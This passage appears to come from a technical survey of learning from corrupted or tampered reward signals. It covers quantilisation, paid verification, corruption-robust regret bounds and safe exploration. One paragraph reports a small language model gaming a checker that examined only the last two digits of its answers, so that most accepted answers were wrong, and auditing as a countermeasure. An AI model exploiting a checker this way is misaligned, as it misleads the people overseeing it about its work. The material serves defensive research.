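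Their smallest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. Each pair in the table lists the reward of state 1, then state 2, and a dash means no reading.

| Feedback | Reading in state 1 | Reading in state 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

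With decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of rewards. That pair could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible, so it learns the true rewards. With ordinary feedback, either reading could be the false one, and the agent can rule out only (1, 0).

The agent was lucky here, because the two states agreed. If they had disagreed, it could not have told which was corrupt. To guarantee that the agent learns the true reward of every state, Everitt and colleagues require each state to meet one of two conditions, where $q$ is the largest possible number of corrupt states:

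- the agent can read its reward from a state known to be trustworthy, or
- the agent can read its reward from more than $2q$ states.

In the second case the agent takes a majority vote. Out of $2q+1$ readings, at most $q$ are false, so at least $q+1$ give the true reward. If one state may be corrupt, the agent needs to read each reward from three places. Once it knows the true rewards, it can use standard methods to reach sublinear regret. Everitt and colleagues prove that the Bayesian agent, which did badly before, also has sublinear regret in this case.

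The proof does not guarantee that the agent is safe while it learns. The agent gathers its readings by wandering at random until it has seen everything it needs. The expected time is at most $4D|A|^{2D}|S|^3$ steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. For a five-by-five grid with four moves, this bound is about two quadrillion steps. A real random walk would be far quicker, but it would still take the agent through dangerous squares. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always get back from any state it reaches, so it does not show how to learn safely where some mistakes are permanent.

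Whether designers can meet the conditions depends on how they teach the agent. A person's occasional careful evaluations can satisfy the first condition if the agent receives them in a controlled place such as a laboratory. Stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere, so an agent that learns values from them may satisfy the second condition. An agent that infers rewards by watching an expert act is in a weaker position, because the expert's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues give a case in which such an agent misreads the expert's actions in one state, concludes that the expert wants to be there, and receives no evidence about this from other states.

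The majority vote suits faulty sensors, since a sensor that fails in one room may work in the next. It does not correct the errors of a supervisor who misjudges a situation the same way wherever the agent asks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such errors call for different assumptions.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that cannot get richer data can still avoid relying entirely on the highest reading. It can quantilise, which means choosing at random among options that look good enough. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the danger of full optimisation with an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation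 to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe, but a strict search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one.

In the version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. To see how well it does, suppose that at most $q$ of the $|S|$ states are corrupt and that high rewards are common, so that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all states clear the threshold. At worst, all $q$ corrupt states clear it too and pay nothing. The agent's expected true reward per round is then at least

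$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right)$$

A higher threshold improves the reward of the honest states in the draw but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits the average regret per round to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. For the ten bays with two false readings, it is 0.69, which is better than the Bayesian robot's 0.9 but still not good. To set the threshold, the designer also has to know roughly how many states are corrupt.

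Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, which each gave a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared the quantiliser with ε-greedy Q-learning and with a softmax version that takes better-looking actions more often. The table shows average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

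| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile, and softmax also spent most of its time there. Randomising over actions, as softmax does, doesn't help much because many actions may lead to the same corrupt state. The quantiliser did much better with two or four goals, but with one goal its result depended heavily on the threshold. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid and a guaranteed average reward of at least 0.64, but the guarantee doesn't apply here because most tiles give a reward of only 0.1.

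The averages also hide how much results vary between runs. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, a random pick earns 0.9 in four cases out of five and nothing in the fifth, for an average of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.36. The measured values at $\delta = 0.2$ were 0.74 and 0.35, which fits an agent that ends up on the corrupt tile in about one run in five and stays there. Few designers would accept that risk if the tile were dangerous as well as worthless.

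In real tasks, an agent can seldom stay in one rewarding state. Everitt and colleagues extend the method to these tasks by sampling among policies that draw their rewards from different states, but they call the extension unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee is often weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects more broadly that weaker optimisation restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is accurate, and expresses doubt that the approach is worth the lost performance.

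A related method keeps the agent close to a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on work by Laidlaw and colleagues, who assume a known correlation between observed and true reward while the agent follows the reference policy. The weaker the correlation, the closer the agent has to stay to that policy. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions of behaviour come from. The same question applies to reference policies, which are themselves a kind of feedback that the attacker must not have tampered with.

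### When the corruption moves

So far, the corruption function has stayed fixed throughout learning, so each state is either always corrupt or always honest, and a corrupt state distorts a given reward the same way every time. Everitt and colleagues leave changing corruption as an open question, but their proofs show what an attacker who watches the agent could do.

The majority vote still works if the attacker controls the same $q$ states throughout but changes the false readings there from one visit to the next. The vote relies only on the uncorrupted states, which still outnumber the corrupted ones. It also works if the attacker picks the states while the agent is learning, provided the attacker corrupts no more than $q$ different states over the whole run.

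An attacker who can move is far more dangerous. Suppose the robot can ask about the narrow corridor from five inspection points, and the attacker has a jammer that affects one point at a time. If the attacker follows the robot around, all five readings are false and they all agree. Three readings would be enough only if the jammer stayed at one point. The number $q$ must therefore count every place the attacker can corrupt during the run, here all five. The robot would be better off reading the five points simultaneously, since the jammer could then falsify only one of the readings.

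The quantiliser's regret bound holds if the attacker chooses the corrupt states in advance, knowing the algorithm but not the outcome of the random draw. Falsifying readings after the draw does no harm either, because the agent has stopped using them. But an attacker who follows the agent during its initial tour can report high rewards in bad states and low rewards in good ones, so that every state above the threshold is bad and choosing among them at random does not help.

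A stationary attacker can have the same effect by controlling something that several sources share. If all five inspection points send their readings through one server, whoever controls the server can alter all five readings, and three are enough to reverse the vote. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every source is corrupt in a consistent way. Protection depends on how many separate systems the attacker would have to break into.

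A good track record does not prove that a source is safe. *Embedded Agency* notes that adversaries have a reason to hold back until testing is over. Only a guarantee based on a trusted source holds against an attacker who is watching, provided the attacker never has access to that source.

### Paying for verified rewards

A trusted source of feedback may be a secure connection, an engineer's inspection, or an audit by someone who knows the right answer. These are usually expensive, so the learner has to decide how often to use them. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) analyses this choice for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker is strong, but in any round the learner can use the trusted source to see the true reward.

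Their simplest method has two phases. During the first, the learner tries the actions and verifies every reward until it can name the best action with an error probability of at most $1/T$. It then repeats that action for the rest of the run and ignores all readings. The attacker can falsify everything in the second phase without affecting the learner. In expectation, the method needs a number of checks of order

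$$\sum_{i \neq i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where $i^*$ is the best action and $\Delta_i$ is the gap between its average reward and that of action $i$. Its regret is of order $\log T$ for fixed gaps, the same order as without an attack, however much the attacker tampers. A second method spreads the checks over the run and gives guarantees of the same order.

For the two corridors, with a gap of 0.4, the formula gives about 86 checks for a million trips and about 130 for a billion, before a constant factor. The number of checks grows slowly with the number of trips but rises sharply as the gap between actions shrinks. With a gap of 0.04, a million trips would require about 8,600 checks. Rangi and colleagues also prove that a learner whose number of checks is of lower order than $\log T$ cannot keep its regret to order $\log T$ against every attack.

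If the attacker has no limit, however, and the learner can verify at most $B$ rewards, its regret on some task with $K$ actions is at least of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. With two actions, 200 checks and a million rounds, this is 100,000, up to a constant. This is compatible with the previous result because the difficult task depends on the cap. Its gap is about $\sqrt{K/B}$, which is too small to detect with $B$ checks. If each check reduces the learner's reward by one unit, the total loss from checks and regret is at least of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. The learner can do better if the attacker also has a corruption budget, but Rangi and colleagues leave open whether limited checks give an efficient defence against a strong attacker whose budget is unknown.

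*Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (Shi, 2026) extends the idea to several learners who choose from the same actions and share what they find. Before altering a reading, the attacker sees the action and whether the learner will verify it, but a verified reading is true regardless. Each learner can recommend an action to the others, with an estimate of its value based only on verified rewards. The team needs a total number of checks of order $K/\Delta^2$, times a logarithmic factor, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. After that many checks, the bound on the team's regret no longer depends on the amount of tampering, even if the attacker can falsify a constant fraction of all readings. In simulations with 20 actions, regret fell sharply once the number of checks passed this threshold.

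Moya and colleagues tested audits on a small language model. The task was to replace digits according to given rules, but the checker examined only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers and made the errors they found less likely through an adjustment to the training, designed not to slow the rise in accepted answers. The share of correct answers was 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

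This is a large effect, but the conditions were favourable. The prompts encouraged one kind of error, copying the hint, so correcting a few cases probably helped with the rest. The checker was also a fixed program, whereas an attacker who could see which answers would escape an audit could save the false approvals for those. Auditing a quarter of all accepted answers also requires far more checks than the logarithmic number in the bandit results, which apply to a handful of actions that the learner tries repeatedly.

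The learner also has to draw the right conclusion from a verified reading. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave language models a version of the mirror-world problem. Two buttons seem to swap their payouts, either because the payouts have changed or because the source reporting them has begun to state the opposite of each result. The models also see one verified result next to what the source reported for that round. They know that a source which starts misreporting does so in every later round, so this comparison settles the matter. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B identified a false source at least 99% of the time. But when nothing had changed and the source was honest, they called it false 38% and 26% of the time, respectively. Nik Khah treats the 38% as the firm result because the Llama figure failed one of the checks set before the experiment. Both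 models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the result may not hold for newer models that can reason first. An agent with this bias would discard good feedback despite having proof that it was sound.

One verified record is enough in that game only because a source that starts reporting falsely never reports truthfully again. An attacker who sees which rounds are checked could report accurately in those rounds. Each check would then establish the reward for that round but reveal nothing about the source's other reports. The methods of Rangi and colleagues and of Shi therefore use verified rewards to identify the best action directly, rather than to decide which sources to believe.

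Rangi and colleagues study bandits and leave the extension to RL for future work. An RL agent may have to travel through unsafe states to verify their rewards. Even in the simplest case, an agent can verify the result of an action only after taking it. Suppose the warehouse robot has a perfectly reliable contact sensor and has to find out whether the narrow corridor causes scrapes on 10% of trips or on the permitted 5%. It needs roughly 300 trips to keep the chance of error at 5% either way. If the true rate is 10%, about 30 of those trips will end in a scrape.

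## Bounding the damage by the amount of tampering

Trusted feedback is often unavailable. An advertiser cannot verify every click, and a recommender system has no secure record of what its users think. But attackers are limited because fake accounts cost money, and most clicks and ratings are genuine. Many researchers therefore accept that the learner will receive some false readings and may never identify them. They look for a guarantee that regret grows slowly with the corruption budget $C$ and returns to its usual level when $C$ is zero.

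This approach requires neither a secure sensor nor assumptions about the attacker's goal. If the protection barely reduces performance when nobody tampers, designers can leave it on all the time. The guarantee can't be much better than an added loss of order $C$, because an attacker with budget $C$ can always make the first rounds uninformative. If $C$ approaches the total number of rounds, the guarantee no longer meaningfully limits the loss, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies.

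### Making room for false readings

An attacker who reported 0 after every narrow trip made the UCB robot lose nearly 4,000 in reward over 10,000 trips, with about 45 units of tampering. The attack worked because it pushed the narrow corridor's index below its true value of 1. Suppose the robot knows that the changes sum to at most $C$. After $n_a$ trips down a corridor, they can have shifted its average by at most $C/n_a$, so the robot adds that amount to its bonus:

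$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}} + \frac{C}{n_a}$$

With $C = 100$, the attack fails. After the first 100 narrow trips, the new term equals 1, so the index stays above the true value even if every trip read 0. The robot keeps returning to the narrow corridor until the attacker's budget runs out. Over 10,000 trips it takes the wide corridor about 425 times and loses about 170. The attacker would do better to exaggerate the wide corridor's rewards, but the robot would still lose only about 280.

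The protection makes the robot explore more. If nobody tampers, the robot takes the wide corridor about 410 times instead of 94 and loses about 165 instead of 38. The protection also fails if the allowance is too small. An attacker with 260 units can report 0 after every narrow trip in the run, and a robot that allows for only 100 loses nearly 3,900.

Lykouris and colleagues show that the same correction works in tasks with states. The sum of $C/n$ over $T$ visits is about $C\ln T$, so the allowance adds to the regret rather than multiplying it. They also point out that an allowance of order $\sqrt T$ does not increase the order of the worst-case regret, which is already $\sqrt T$ without an attack. However, a learner with such a large allowance gives up the much lower regret that is possible when the best actions are clearly better than the rest.

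### Why ruling out actions can take too long

Designers seldom know $C$. In bandits, a learner can manage without it by using action elimination. The learner keeps a list of actions that could still be best, picks among them at random, and removes one only when the data clearly rule it out. An attacker can't use one or two false readings to stop it from trying a good action, the way they stopped the optimistic robot.

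This approach can fail badly when a task has many steps. Suppose a robot must choose left or right at each of 20 junctions. One turn leads to the next junction and the other to a dead end, and the only reward is at the end of the route. Until the robot has reached that reward, no reading distinguishes a good turn from a bad one, so elimination rules out neither. A robot that picks at random completes the route about once in a million trips.

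Lykouris and colleagues prove that with $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, a learner of this kind can lose at least an eighth of the available reward on average over any number of episodes up to $A^H/4$. For 20 junctions, that is about 260,000 trips, even without tampering. An optimistic robot does far better because, once it knows that a dead end gives no reward, it plans a route to places it hasn't tried. A robust learner therefore needs to direct its exploration as an optimistic one does, but without being so quick to abandon an action after a few bad readings.

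### Quick learners under sturdy supervision

The solution by Lykouris and colleagues (first circulated in 2019, journal version 2025) runs about $\log T$ learners in parallel. Their $C$ counts corrupted episodes, however much the adversary changes in each.

Each learner keeps its own sample of the episodes. Learner 1 records about half of them, learner 2 about a quarter, and learner $\ell$ a fraction of about $2^{-\ell}$. If the adversary corrupts eight episodes, learner 3 records one of them on average, so a small extra allowance is enough to keep its estimates valid. Higher-numbered learners are safer still, but they have little data and so learn more slowly than the lower-numbered learners, which the adversary can mislead.

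The more robust learners limit which actions the faster ones can choose. Before each episode, each learner computes which actions could still be best in each state and passes this list to the next, faster learner, which chooses optimistically from that list only. If false feedback has led a learner to favor a bad action, it must stop taking that action once a more robust learner has ruled it out.

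In a task with states, the quick learner may lead the agent to states the sturdy learner has never visited, and the sturdy learner would then have no data with which to judge the quick learner's choices. The algorithm therefore sometimes transfers control to a sturdier learner partway through an episode. That learner, or one sturdier still, chooses the remaining actions and so gathers data about the states the quicker learner visits. Every learner also uses the data from all episodes, with a larger allowance for corruption.

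For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps in total, the regret is at most

$$(C+1)\cdot\tilde O\Big(\min\{\sqrt{SAT},\,G\} + AS(C+S)\Big)\cdot \mathrm{poly}(H)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is a power of the episode length, and $G$ measures how hard it is to tell good actions from bad ones. $G$ is small when the best action in each state has a clear lead. In that case, regret grows only logarithmically with $T$ for a fixed $C$.

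Ignoring factors other than $C$ and $T$, the bound is roughly $(1+C)\sqrt T + C^2$. Over a million episodes, this is 1,000 without corruption, 11,100 with ten corrupted episodes, and 111,000 with a hundred, which is 11% of the maximum possible loss. With a thousand corrupted episodes, the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss, so it guarantees nothing even though 99.9% of the episodes are clean.

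The factor $C+1$ comes from how slowly the supervisor learns. A learner that can tolerate $C$ corrupted episodes receives data from only about one episode in $C$, so it needs about $C$ times as long to rule out a bad action. During that time, the quicker learners may keep choosing that action.

### Adding C instead of multiplying by it

Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) removed this multiplication in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method treats each complete policy as one action in a bandit and never permanently discards a policy. It works in epochs, each about four times as long as the one before. A policy that seemed to trail the best by $\Delta$ in one epoch gets about $1/\Delta^2$ trials in the next. If tampering made a good policy look bad early on, later epochs supply enough clean data to correct its estimated value.

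Chen and colleagues also measure tampering more finely. They add up the sizes of the changes, with $C^r$ for rewards and $C^p$ for transitions, so many tiny changes no longer count as many ruined episodes. Against a weak adversary, their regret is of order

$$\min\{\sqrt T,\,G'\} + (1+C^p)(C^p+C^r)$$

where $G'$ again measures the difficulty of the task, this time through the gaps between whole policies. If the adversary changes only rewards, $C^p$ is zero and the added loss is simply $C^r$. If it also changes transitions, the bound contains a squared term and becomes useless once $C^p$ reaches about $\sqrt T$.

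The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest because it has to compare an enormous number of policies. A task with ten states, two actions and five steps has $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, about a quadrillion.

### Learning without knowing C

*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei, Dann and Zimmert, removed the squared term with an efficient algorithm. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt T + C$, where $C$ is the sum over all rounds of the largest change the adversary makes in each round, across all states and actions. This matches a known lower bound, and the algorithm does not need $C$ as an input.

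The method runs several copies of a learner that needs to know $C$, such as an optimistic learner with an enlarged bonus, and gives each copy a different guess of $C$. In a run of $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, the guesses are about $\sqrt T = 1{,}000$, then 2,000, 4,000 and so on. Starting with a lower guess would not improve the worst-case bound. In each round, the algorithm picks one copy at random to act. The copy with the lowest guess acts in about half the rounds, the next in about a quarter, and the next in about an eighth.

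A copy that acts in a quarter of the rounds encounters only about a quarter of the corruption, so its allowance can be a quarter of its guess at the total corruption. A copy with twice the guess acts in half as many rounds, so all the allowances are about the same size. The more cautious copies therefore add little to the regret.

The algorithm also compares how much reward the copies earn per round. If all the guesses are high enough, the copies should earn similar amounts, within known margins. If the copy with the lowest guess earns clearly less than a more cautious one, its guess must be too low. The algorithm then drops that copy and restarts with the next guess as the lowest.

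Not knowing $C$ therefore worsens the bound only by a factor that grows with the number of guesses. This factor is logarithmic, since going from 1,000 to a million takes only about ten doublings. A more elaborate version replaces $\sqrt T$ with $1/\Delta$ when $1/\Delta$ is smaller, where $\Delta$ is the best policy's lead over the second best. It requires a single best policy, because a tie makes $\Delta$ zero.

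Linear MDPs, where actions share features, are harder. The efficient version of the method has regret of order $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$. Another version achieves $\sqrt T + C$, but takes too much computation to be practical. Even when the adversary is known to corrupt at most $C$ rounds, a straightforward extension of the standard optimistic algorithm can have regret of order $\sqrt{CT}$.

The table shows the value of each bound over a million rounds, ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the task. It counts each corrupted round as one unit of $C$. A dash means the bound exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing.

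| Bound | $C=0$ | $C=10$ | $C=100$ | $C=1{,}000$ | $C=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues: $(1+C)\sqrt T + C^2$ | 1,000 | 11,100 | 111,000 | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues: $\sqrt T + C^2$ | 1,000 | 1,100 | 11,000 | – | – |
| Wei and colleagues, linear, efficient: $\sqrt{(1+C)T}$ | 1,000 | 3,300 | 10,000 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| Wei and colleagues, finite: $\sqrt T + C$ | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

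The last column assumes an attacker who can falsify 1% of all rounds, a realistic threat for a site with many fake users. Only the bound in the bottom row keeps the loss close to 1%.

### When a fixed share of the rewards is false

If an attacker falsifies a constant share of the readings, the total amount of tampering grows with the length of the run. More data then cannot remove the error completely, but the learner can still limit it.

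Ordinary Q-learning does not bound the damage, even when few rewards are tampered with. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, give an example with two actions whose true rewards are 1 and −1. Suppose that one reading in a hundred for the better action is −299 instead of 1. The average reward for that action becomes $0.99 - 2.99 = -2$. If the other action's readings are changed in the opposite way, the learner prefers the worse action. A larger false reading would produce a larger error, without limit.

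In a later paper, *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, the same researchers replace each reading with a trimmed average of all the rewards so far for that state and action. The learner uses half of the readings to decide which values are plausible and averages those in the other half that fall within this range. It also ignores any average that is too large to be credible, since trimming can occasionally fail. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rewards is false, the error in the learned values shrinks to the order of

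$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \sqrt\varepsilon$$

if the task and the amount of noise stay fixed. The size of the false readings no longer matters.

The paper's two tasks with identical readings show that no method can avoid the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ term when rewards are noisy. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 on one trip in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is 0.1, which is $\sqrt{0.01}$, and the standard deviation is about 1. Suppose another action never gives a reward, but an attacker inserts a false 10 on one trip in a hundred. The readings look the same, so the learner can't tell whether the tens are real. If future rewards carry a discount factor of 0.9, the same error at every step totals ten times as much.

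This argument works only if the rewards are noisy. If an action always gives the same reward and fewer than half of the readings are false, the learner can recover that reward exactly by taking the median of the readings.

These results are less informative about exploration than the regret bounds, because they cover only the accuracy of the final estimates when a fixed policy that tries every action collects the data. The attacker can choose false values based on everything that has happened so far, but it can corrupt only randomly selected steps, so it cannot save its tampering for the most important ones.

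### A few readings of any size

Gaussian processes are statistical models that predict an unknown function from nearby readings and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee for methods based on these models that depends additively on the summed budget $C$, whereas earlier work multiplied $C$ by at least $\sqrt T$. Its learner rarely switches between actions, so it can average many readings of the same one, and an attacker has to tamper more to shift that average. But the learner must be given $C$, and a summed budget cannot cover a single outlier of unlimited size, which is a problem for Gaussian process methods.

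Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) limit the number of false readings instead of their size. Their model gives full weight to readings within a plausible distance of a reference value and progressively less to those further away. When there are no false readings, regret has the same order as for the standard method. The guarantee for corrupted readings holds even if the attacker sees each query before deciding whether to corrupt the answer.

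But the number of false readings has to be small. With $n$ false readings over $T$ queries, regret for a smooth function is at most of order $n^2\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. This bound is sublinear in $T$ only if $n$ grows more slowly than $T^{1/4}$, which is about 30 for a million queries. With that many queries, ten false readings raise the bound from 1,000 to 100,000.

A more adaptive version uses the model's own predictions as the reference value. This makes better use of the data, but false readings can now move the reference so far that the method starts to discount true ones. The provable tolerance falls to about $T^{1/7}$, or seven false readings in a million. Ezzerg and colleagues suspect that the proofs are too pessimistic, because both versions tolerated about $T^{1/3}$ false readings in their experiments. In one experiment, an adversary crashed some of the runs while the learner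 was tuning an image classifier, and each crash was recorded as a score of −2. The standard method became too cautious and avoided good settings, while the robust methods largely ignored the crashes. The experiment lasted only 140 steps, with about five crashes, so it provides little evidence about much longer runs.

### What a strong adversary adds

The parallel learners of Lykouris and colleagues and the guessing method of Wei and colleagues both rely on a random draw that the adversary cannot see in advance. An adversary who knew which learner was about to act could direct all the corruption at the cautious ones, which are robust only because they normally receive a small share of it. Chen and colleagues have a separate algorithm that handles a strong adversary, also without knowing $C$. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T + (C^p+C^r)^2$. With 100 units of false rewards and no false transitions,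 the added term is 10,000, compared with 100 against a weak adversary.

Seeing the action helps the adversary. Suppose a robot can work in any of ten bays, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the rest 0. A strong adversary with a budget of 50 reports 0 whenever the robot works in the good bay and does nothing otherwise. All ten bays look identical until the robot has visited the good one more than 50 times. If it visits them evenly, it works about 450 rounds in the wrong bays.

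A weak adversary must choose how to tamper before it knows which bay the robot will visit. To hide the good bay, it must prepare a false reading for that bay in every round, and each false reading uses one unit of its budget even if the robot goes elsewhere. The 50 units run out after 50 rounds, when the robot has spent only about 45 rounds in the wrong bays.

For linear bandits, where each action has $d$ features, researchers have worked out the difference almost exactly. The strong adversary's budget $C$ adds up the changes to the readings the learner receives. The weak adversary's budget, $C_\infty$, adds up the largest change prepared for any action in each round, so it is never smaller than $C$ for the same attack. The best achievable regret, up to logarithms, is of order

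$$d\sqrt T + \sqrt d\,C_\infty \ \text{ (weak)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d\sqrt T + d\,C \ \text{ (strong)}$$

With 100 features, each unit of corruption costs about 10 against a weak adversary and 100 against a strong one.

Researchers already had matching results for both adversaries when the true rewards follow a fixed rule. Di and Gu provided them for true rewards that an adversary may also change from round to round. The previous bound against a strong adversary had a leading term of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$. With 100 features and a million rounds, this term is a million, as large as the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. Di and Gu reduced the term to $d\sqrt T$, or 100,000. To stop a strong adversary from exploiting the heavy weights on rare actions, they limit each reading's influence using a separate quantity for each action that never decreases during the run. The algorithm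 requires $C$ as an input. For a continuous range of actions, it must also divide the range so finely that it is impractical with many features.

Bogunovic and colleagues describe an even weaker adversary, studied by Kirschner and Krause, whose corruption can change from round to round but can't depend on the action. Kirschner and Krause's learner can keep its regret close to the usual level even if every reading is false, because it relies on comparisons between actions. Adding 0.3 to every reading, for example, doesn't change which action scores higher. A budget therefore means little unless we also know what the attacker can see and which readings it can change separately.

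### Regret bounds and safety

The main objection to this approach is that low regret does not make a learner safe. A regret bound of 1,100 over a million trips allows 1,100 trips with the worst possible outcome, at any point. The proofs also assume that each episode starts afresh, so wrecking the robot loses at most one episode's reward, but a robot wrecked in a real warehouse might never work again.

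Regret also doesn't measure any harm that the reward leaves out. The robot that always takes the narrow corridor has no regret relative to the policy that earns the most reward. But it scrapes a rack on 10% of trips when the limit is 5%, so its positive violation grows by 0.05 on every trip. Robust optimism can make exploration more dangerous. The extra $C/n$ in the index made the robot take the worse corridor four times as often, and the result would be the same if that corridor were worse because it was dangerous.

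Defenders of regret bounds can reply that the proofs produce something safe methods need, namely confidence intervals that remain valid under tampering. An optimistic learner acts on the favourable end of the interval. A cautious one can use the same interval and act on the unfavourable end. Bogunovic and colleagues prove such an interval for Gaussian processes, which some safe-exploration methods use to decide whether a new state is safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value $f(x)$ of every action $x$ satisfies

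$$|\tilde\mu(x) - f(x)| \le \left(\beta + \frac{C\sqrt{u}}{u_{\min}\lambda}\right)\sigma(x)$$

Here $\tilde\mu$ is the estimate from possibly false readings, $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, $\beta$ allows for ordinary noise, $u$ is the number of readings, $u_{\min}$ is the fewest readings for any action tried, and $\lambda$ is a fixed setting of the model. The second term disappears if there is no tampering. Tampering widens the interval in proportion to $C$, but the interval narrows again if the learner repeats each action often enough.

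Widening the interval is a good defence, but it slows the learner down. Suppose the robot considers a third corridor, where it would scrape a rack on 2% of trips, and the limit is still 5%. An attacker can silence the contact sensor up to five times. Ignoring ordinary noise, the robot can't rely on the corridor until $5/n$ falls below 0.03, the gap between the scrape rate and the limit, where $n$ is the number of readings. That takes 167 readings. If the attacker can silence 50 scrapes, the robot needs 1,667.

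The robot also has to collect these readings safely. If the only known bound is one scrape per trip, it can try the new corridor on one trip in twenty and otherwise use the wide one, which never causes a scrape. Even if every trip through the new corridor caused a scrape, the expected number would be only 0.05 per trip. At that rate, 167 readings take about 3,300 trips and 1,667 take about 33,000, although the robot could try the new corridor more often as the evidence improves. This works only because the limit applies to the average and the robot already has a harmless alternative. If even one scrape were unacceptable, the robot could not take the first reading.

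Knowing $C$ also matters much more for safety than for regret. The method of Wei and colleagues can start with a guess that is too low, because the mistake shows up when one copy earns less reward than another, and the lost reward is small compared with the total. A learner that tested its safety assumptions this way might break the limit before detecting that its allowance was too small. To avoid that, someone has to set an upper bound on the tampering before the robot starts.

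## Keeping a safety limit while learning from tampered readings

A learner can have low regret and still cause serious harm, so the third view requires it to stay within the safety limit in every round.

Researchers who take this view let a learner act only where the evidence so far indicates that it will stay within the limit. An attacker who wants to cause harm then has to make dangerous actions look safe, whereas against an optimistic learner it is enough to make good actions look bad.

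### How a safe set grows

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from a few settings known to be safe and gradually adds others. They tested it on recommending films without suggesting any the user would strongly dislike, and on choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries.

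Besides a safe starting point, SafeOpt needs a confidence interval for the cost at each setting and a limit $L$ on how fast the cost can change between settings. If costs must stay below a limit $b$, the safe set in round $t$ is

$$S_t=\bigcup_{x\in S_{t-1}}\{x' : u_t(x)+L\,d(x,x')\le b\}$$

where $u_t(x)$ is the upper end of the interval for the cost at $x$, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the two settings. A new setting joins the set if its cost would stay within the limit even in the worst case, with the neighbour's cost at the top of its interval and the largest possible rise from there.

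From the safe set, SafeOpt picks out the settings that might be the best and those whose readings might enlarge the set, then tries whichever has the widest interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe and it eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. It may miss a better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

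*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for $L$, which is hard to choose in practice. The method allows a setting when the Gaussian process itself predicts with high confidence that the setting is safe. It then tries the setting that should reveal the most about whether other settings are safe.

Both proofs assume that errors in the safety readings average to zero. An attacker who makes every reading slightly too low breaks this assumption. Both methods also never remove a setting from the safe set. This is harmless while the confidence intervals are valid, but it makes a mistake caused by false readings permanent. In SafeOpt, later untampered readings may produce an interval that doesn't overlap with the earlier intervals. An operator could treat this as an alarm, but by then the learner may already have used the unsafe setting.

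### How much tampering makes an unsafe setting look safe

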